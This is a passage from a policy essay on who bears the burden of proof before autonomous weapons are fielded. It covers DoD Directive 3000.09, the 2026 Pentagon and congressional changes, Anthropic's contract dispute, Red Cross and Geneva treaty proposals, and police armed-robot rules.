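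Schmitt and Thurnher's own design comes close to refusal by default. People would set limits on doubt before launch, and the weapon would disengage or ask an operator if the doubt exceeded those limits. Schmitt and Thurnher expect armies to set strict limits, partly because no person would be there to intervene. They would accept more doubt on an active battlefield than in a quiet area. A default-deny system can also make this distinction by changing the threshold in its permission.

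Their proposal's main weakness is that the weapon must measure its own uncertainty, which they admit would be very difficult. A rule about doubt would not have stopped the overconfident classifier in the earlier valley example. But the commander had good reason to doubt a classifier the army had tested only in a desert. The rule would work better if it also applied to the commander's doubts about the machine.

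Human Rights Watch goes further and argues that the problems are "intrinsic and immutable", so the world needs a new treaty. As a founder of the campaign for that treaty, it has a stake in this conclusion, just as Schmitt and Thurnher had ties to a military that might buy the weapons. Its claim that machines will probably never read people as well as people do is risky, given how quickly AI has improved. Its case is strongest for policing, where a robot would have to judge what one person intends and try to calm them, and weakest for a ship's gun that fires only at missiles.

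Schmitt and Thurnher are right that the law of armed conflict already forbids reckless use of autonomous weapons. But it mostly judges commanders by whether they acted reasonably given what they could have known about the weapon. A commander can't know how a drone will behave on a crowded road unless somebody has tested it in similar conditions and reported the failures.

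## Who must show that a weapon may be fielded

Fielding rules determine who must run those tests and what happens to the weapon if the results are missing or unclear. They do this by placing the burden of proof either on the people who want the weapon or on the people who object to it.

Suppose an army tests a new drone in 30 attacks, and it chooses the right target every time. A drone that errs in 1% of attacks would get through 30 tests without a mistake about three times in four, and one that errs in 5% would do so about one time in five. The tests therefore can't show whether the error rate is above or below 1%. The army would have to keep the drone out of service if its sponsors must prove that the rate is below 1%, but could field it if critics must prove that the rate is above 1%. Evidence about new weapons is often this thin, so the burden of proof can matter more than the test results.

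### Two weapons under Directive 3000.09

Under the Department of Defense's 2023 directive, the burden falls on whichever military service or agency wants the weapon. The directive bans no type of weapon. Horowitz told reporters at its release that it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system", as Breaking Defense (2023) reported. It requires senior approval for autonomous weapons, with four exempt classes:

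- weapons that only ever work semi-autonomously
- operator-supervised weapons that defend crewed vehicles, or bases with people in them, against sudden or massed attacks
- operator-supervised weapons that defend unmanned vehicles on operations
- weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, against equipment

The two defensive classes cover only weapons that select *materiel*, meaning equipment, as their targets.

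Two example weapons are a version of the valley-road drone that searches for rocket launchers by itself and an automatic gun that shoots down small drones over a base like Tower 22.

| | Hunting drone | Base gun |
|---|---|---|
| Does an operator choose each target? | No | No |
| Does it defend people against a sudden or massed attack? | No | Yes |
| Can an operator stop it in time? | Perhaps not, if the link fails | Yes |
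| Does it select only equipment? | Yes | Yes |
| Senior review | Before development and before fielding | None |
| If no senior official acts | It stays out of service | Ordinary purchasing rules decide |

The under secretaries for policy and for research and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must all sign off on the hunting drone before formal development. At this stage they mostly check designs and plans. The drone's sponsors have to show that the design accounts for risks to people and objects that aren't targets, that they have a plan for realistic tests, and that lawyers have done a preliminary review.

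For the review before fielding, the under secretary for acquisition takes the place of the under secretary for research among the three officials. By then, the sponsors must already have demonstrated the controls and the training, installed the safety features and completed the legal review. They must also have a way to notice when the drone's surroundings or use change enough to cause failures. If the three officials don't approve, the directive's flow chart ends with "Do not develop or field the system", so an official who never answers has the same effect as one who refuses.

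The base gun is exempt from all this, but the army still has to test it and review its legality. The army would need the senior review if it wanted the gun to fire at people climbing the fence, if the gun guarded a depot where nobody worked, or if the gun fired too fast for its operator to prevent unacceptable damage.

The argument for exempting the gun is the same as the general argument for firing, that delay can kill the people the gun protects. But the exempt classes include the kind of weapon with the worst accident record. Crewed aircraft count as materiel, so a Patriot battery that defends a base from aircraft and missiles could qualify, even though Patriots killed three airmen in 2003. A senior official could spend a week asking whether the gun's identification equipment works before the army buys it, without delaying any engagement. For drone defences, the Pentagon is instead moving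 towards faster approval. Hegseth's November memo is meant to reform what is now a long process, according to Vincent.

### Ways around the review

A sponsor can avoid the senior review by classifying a weapon as semi-autonomous. The hunting drone would be exempt if an operator had to pick each truck. If it can also pick trucks itself, it needs approval, even if the army promises not to use that mode. Each claim of exemption must be documented before development and again before fielding, but the working group that could check the claim advises only on request.

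Updates raise a harder problem. A drone needs a new review if changes to its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures take it outside the earlier approval. The directive also requires engineers to show that they can quickly reprogram the weapon to correct unintended behaviour. Suppose they retrain a drone that mistakes irrigation pipes for rockets. If the new software needed six new signatures, the army might keep using the faulty version for months, but with no review at all, engineers could replace most of the software that the reviewers had approved. An approval that allows corrections within tested limits would avoid both problems, provided that someone reruns the safety tests after each change.

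The directive sets no test for the urgent military need that justifies a waiver, and no expiry date for waivers. However, a waiver covers only the senior review, so the requirements for testing, legal review and human judgment still apply. LawAI, a legal research institute, lists the autonomous weapons waiver policy in the defence act for fiscal year 2026 among the act's notable AI provisions.

### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

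The review's central standard is that commanders and operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive doesn't define "appropriate". The United States told other governments in 2018 that the right level can differ between weapons, between settings and even between functions of the same weapon.

This flexibility makes sense, since a ship's gun and a drone over a town need different kinds of supervision. But it requires the sponsors to prove something that nobody has specified. The hunting drone's sponsors could argue, like Horowitz, that human judgment before launch is enough. A sceptical reviewer could insist that an operator watch the video and be able to cancel each attack. Both positions are consistent with the wording, so the outcome depends on who holds the three offices.

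Published decisions would show how officials interpret the phrase, but the Pentagon has been "largely unforthcoming" about how it applies the directive to particular weapons, according to DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy*. Without a public count of refusals, outsiders can't tell whether the review stops bad weapons, improves them or approves every weapon submitted.

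### The rewrite ordered in 2026

In January 2026 Hegseth issued an AI strategy that gave priority to speed. It called for contracts that allow "any lawful use" of AI models, and for a board that could waive requirements not set by statute. The strategy did not cancel the directive that requires human judgment, although critics thought it had dropped that requirement because speed seemed to have replaced it as the guiding principle. They did have reason to worry that officials might waive parts of the directive, since it is not a statute.

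President Trump signed the memorandum NSPM-11 on 5 June, so its 90-day deadline for updating the directive fell on 3 September. The memorandum says the new version must "respect the chain of command and operational authorities" and fit its wider policy. That policy calls for removing unnecessary barriers to AI, but also for testing and for systems that people can monitor and correct. The memorandum says America's competitors have little regard for human oversight, but its order for the directive doesn't mention human judgment.

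Ruben Gallego, a Democratic senator and Marine veteran, objected a week later. In a letter that DefenseScoop obtained, he argued that a hasty rewrite could lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths. He also warned that an enemy might trick a poorly tested weapon into such an accident to get the host country to close its bases to American forces. This military argument for a strict fielding default doesn't depend on any view about the ethics of killing by machine.

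The Pentagon does not appear to have published an update. In late July, Just Security described the revision as still to come, and no new text had appeared by early December. The law requires the Pentagon to tell the congressional defence committees within 30 days of changing the directive, but not to tell the public, so an unpublished new version could exist. If officials missed the deadline, the 2023 rules still apply and the sponsors still bear the burden of proof.

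The update could close a gap by covering targeting software, as CSIS proposes. At present, a program that chooses 50 trucks and sends a drone to each might not get the senior review if officials looked only at the drones. CSIS also argues that "indefinite caution is not a neutral posture", because Russia learns from every engagement while the United States deliberates. That is the best argument against placing the burden on sponsors, since an army can't always gather evidence about a weapon it isn't using. But CSIS recommends experimenting in American training and exercises, and the directive doesn't count exercises or experiments as fielding, so the army can collect much of the missing evidence before it needs the second set of signatures.

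The Pentagon also plans an Autonomous Warfare Command to speed up the use of drones. Hegseth announced it on 30 September (Vincent, 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*). A later article, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026), describes a plan to nominate its commander by 7 January and begin operations by 1 October 2027. A new unified command needs authority from Congress. If Congress doesn't legislate, the defence secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary", according to the memo, so congressional inaction would slow the command down without necessarily stopping it.

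The command could improve the review by collecting in one headquarters the failure reports that separate services now hold. But it would also have a strong interest in getting drones into service, which could make the review worse, so it shouldn't be the main judge of whether they are ready.

### What Congress may write into law

The Pentagon wrote the directive for itself and can rewrite it. The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft defence bill, which it finished on 10 June, would make the review a legal requirement. According to the Arms Control Association, the bill would require that operators can supervise the weapons and end an attack, and that the weapons record the data and logic behind each choice of target. The Pentagon would also keep a central record of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. This would cover some of what accident inquiries miss, since they mostly follow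 disasters.

The draft urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomous weapons, and the Republican majority accepted text that largely came from Democratic senators. *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure 'ultimate human responsibility'* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026) reports that the draft also includes much of a proposal by Senator Mark Kelly, who wanted humans to retain authority over lethal force. The draft's only absolute prohibition is on letting AI or autonomous systems decide to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, and it applies regardless of any evidence that they perform well.

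The draft relies on the Pentagon's independent testing office to show that weapons work against enemies who adapt. But the administration asked to cut that office's budget by two-thirds, according to the Arms Control Association. If Congress agreed, either weapons would wait longer for tests or the three officials would have to decide on weaker evidence. Under a strict burden of proof, the officials should wait for the tests, though pressure to field the weapons would push them to approve sooner.

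According to the Senate Armed Services Committee's summary, the bill would also permit a combatant command for robotic and autonomous systems. Other senators wanted separate legislation, and one of them, Adam Schiff, introduced the *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026*, a bill on the design and safety of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons.

By mid-October the full House had passed its version of the defence bill, while the Senate's had only cleared committee (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*). The House committee released a 4,110-page final text on 8 December. The House had not yet voted on it, and the Senate wanted to combine it with other legislation (Smith, 2026, *HASC Releases Final FY2027 NDAA*).

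The U.S. House's *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) includes, in its procurement and research titles, standards for autonomous weapons used against small drones and autonomy requirements for unmanned ships. Neither title has a section on autonomous weapons in general, so the Senate's framework, if it survived, is elsewhere in the bill. If Congress passes nothing, the review remains a policy that the Pentagon can change.

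### A refusal written into a supplier's contract

Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude AI models, tried to set a refusal default from outside the military. Its terms for the Pentagon excluded using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026 the Pentagon demanded that the company allow all lawful uses.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, refused. He argued that current models were not reliable enough to control weapons without a person involved, and that using them this way would endanger soldiers and civilians. He accepted that such weapons might one day be important for national defence, and offered to work with the Pentagon to make the models more reliable. Pentagon officials replied that they had no plans to use Claude this way, but they objected in principle to a private company being able to overrule the military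 on a lawful operation. They said the law and the chain of command already set the limits.

President Trump then ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk. Anthropic sued, and in March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the measures, finding that they were probably unlawful retaliation for the company's public stance. In April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a separate designation under another law while it heard the case. Neither ruling settled how much a supplier may restrict the military's use of its product.

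Anthropic's terms prohibited the use of a model in autonomous weapons until the Pentagon persuaded the company that the model was fit for it. Under the Pentagon's terms, officials don't need the supplier's approval and have to satisfy only the law and their own rules.

The Pentagon is right that a company is a poor choice to make the final decision. Voters can't remove its executives, and it isn't accountable for soldiers who die because they lacked a weapon. But Anthropic knows more than most generals about how its model fails. It also had reason to doubt that a review with an undefined standard and no published decisions would catch those failures. Requiring suppliers to report known weaknesses to the reviewers would use that knowledge without giving the company a veto.

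Contract clauses also restrict less than they seem to. OpenAI agreed to supply the Pentagon under a clause that bars its system from independently directing autonomous weapons where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. This clause may rule out very little, because the 2023 directive doesn't require a person to approve every engagement. Even a stricter clause would cover only one supplier's model, and the military can buy another.

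NSPM-11 turned the Pentagon's position into general policy. It orders agencies to ensure, by contract or otherwise, that no company can block, disable or degrade an AI system that American forces depend on. Agencies must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the policy, though they may grant exceptions of up to a year. The White House *Fact Sheet* adds that eight leading AI companies agreed in May to put their systems on the Pentagon's classified networks.

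This rule has a sound safety reason, because a supplier that can switch off a missile defence can leave a base undefended. But the rule treats a remote switch and a written limit on use as much the same threat, even though a limit that both sides accept before delivery doesn't let anyone disable a weapon during a battle.

### Strict control with listed exceptions

In *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems* (2021), the international lawyer Daniele Amoroso and the philosopher of science Guglielmo Tamburrini propose a much stricter default. Every weapon would need a high level of human control over targeting unless an international agreement listed it as an exception. To get a weapon listed, a government would have to convince others that less human control was enough to prevent unlawful attacks, keep someone accountable, and leave decisions over life and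 death to moral agents.

They base the default on uncertainty about how autonomous weapons behave, the same reasoning as in the 30-run test. When nobody knows the error rate, somebody has to bear the burden of that uncertainty, and they place it on the state that wants the weapon.

The American directive also has a rule with exceptions, but the United States wrote the exceptions itself, and the rule requires a review instead of close human control. Amoroso and Tamburrini's version is harder to evade because a government can't exempt its own weapon, but it is also slower. A navy whose ships already rely on automatic guns would need an exception as soon as the treaty took effect, and a rival could delay it to gain an advantage. The plan would work better if the treaty started with a short list of exceptions that included defences against incoming missiles.

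Since 2021, the International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes the laws of war, has recommended a treaty banning autonomous weapons that target people and those whose effects people can't adequately understand or predict. The treaty would limit what other autonomous weapons can target, where and for how long they can operate, and how many attacks they can make. It would also require that people be able to supervise them and switch them off.

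The ban on unpredictable weapons puts the burden of proof on the state, since a state that couldn't explain how its hunting drone would behave on a busy road couldn't lawfully use it there. The ban on targeting people would apply however well a weapon performed in tests, but the base gun could stay in service as long as it fired only at drones and its operators kept it within the other limits.

### The decision in Geneva

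Governments have discussed these ideas since 2014 under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose amended protocol on mines sets the self-destruction rules described earlier. In 2023 they told a group of experts to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". That wording left open whether the result would be a treaty or a declaration with no legal force. The group was due to report to the convention's review conference in November 2026. The conference extended work on an instrument but did not authorize treaty negotiations.

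The group works by consensus, so any one government can block binding rules by withholding its agreement. Inaction therefore preserves the freedom to field autonomous weapons, whereas under the Pentagon's flow chart it blocks them. Consensus has an advantage, because a treaty that the main military powers reject would not bind the armies most likely to use these weapons. But it also lets those powers postpone the question indefinitely. States that want to move faster could negotiate elsewhere, as others did when they banned anti-personnel mines in 1997.

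Until a treaty on these weapons exists, each country mostly judges its own. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires member states to determine, before adopting a new weapon, whether international law would prohibit it. They need not publish the answer or let anyone else check the tests. If a state neglects the review, the weapon is not automatically unlawful, and no international body is responsible for keeping it out of service.

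### Police robots

California places the burden on the police. Under a 2021 state law, a police force needs its local elected body's approval before it acquires certain military equipment, including unmanned ground vehicles. A force that already owned such equipment had to stop using it if the elected body didn't approve its continued use within 180 days of receiving a proposed policy.

In 2022, San Francisco's police asked the city's Board of Supervisors to approve a policy that would let them kill with remotely controlled robots carrying explosives, but only if someone's life was in imminent danger and no other option would be as good. The board voted 8–3 in favour on 29 November. After protests, it voted by the same margin a week later to forbid lethal use and sent the question back to a committee.

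The police had a serious argument that armed robots could protect officers. In Dallas in 2016, after a gunman had killed five officers and negotiations had failed, police killed him with an explosive carried by a robot, which spared other officers from approaching him. Under San Francisco's ban, officers in a similar standoff would have to wait, find another way to stop the gunman, or risk their lives. Opponents feared that police would use such a robot more readily once a policy allowed it, and that an explosion might injure people nearby. A person controlled the robot in both cities, so the dispute was about whether police should field the weapon, not whether a machine should decide to fire it.

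Later proposals would apply to whole states. A bill introduced in Massachusetts in 2023 would generally prohibit people from making, selling or operating armed robots, with exceptions that include military contractors. In October 2022 six robot makers, including Boston Dynamics, had promised not to arm their general-purpose machines, but their promise doesn't bind other companies.

American aviation law already makes refusal the default for armed drones. Since 2018, nobody may operate a drone carrying a dangerous weapon without authorization from the Federal Aviation Administration. No equivalent national rule covers ground robots. Where state and local laws don't address them either, a police chief may be able to arm one without first showing anyone that it is safe, leaving critics to object afterwards.
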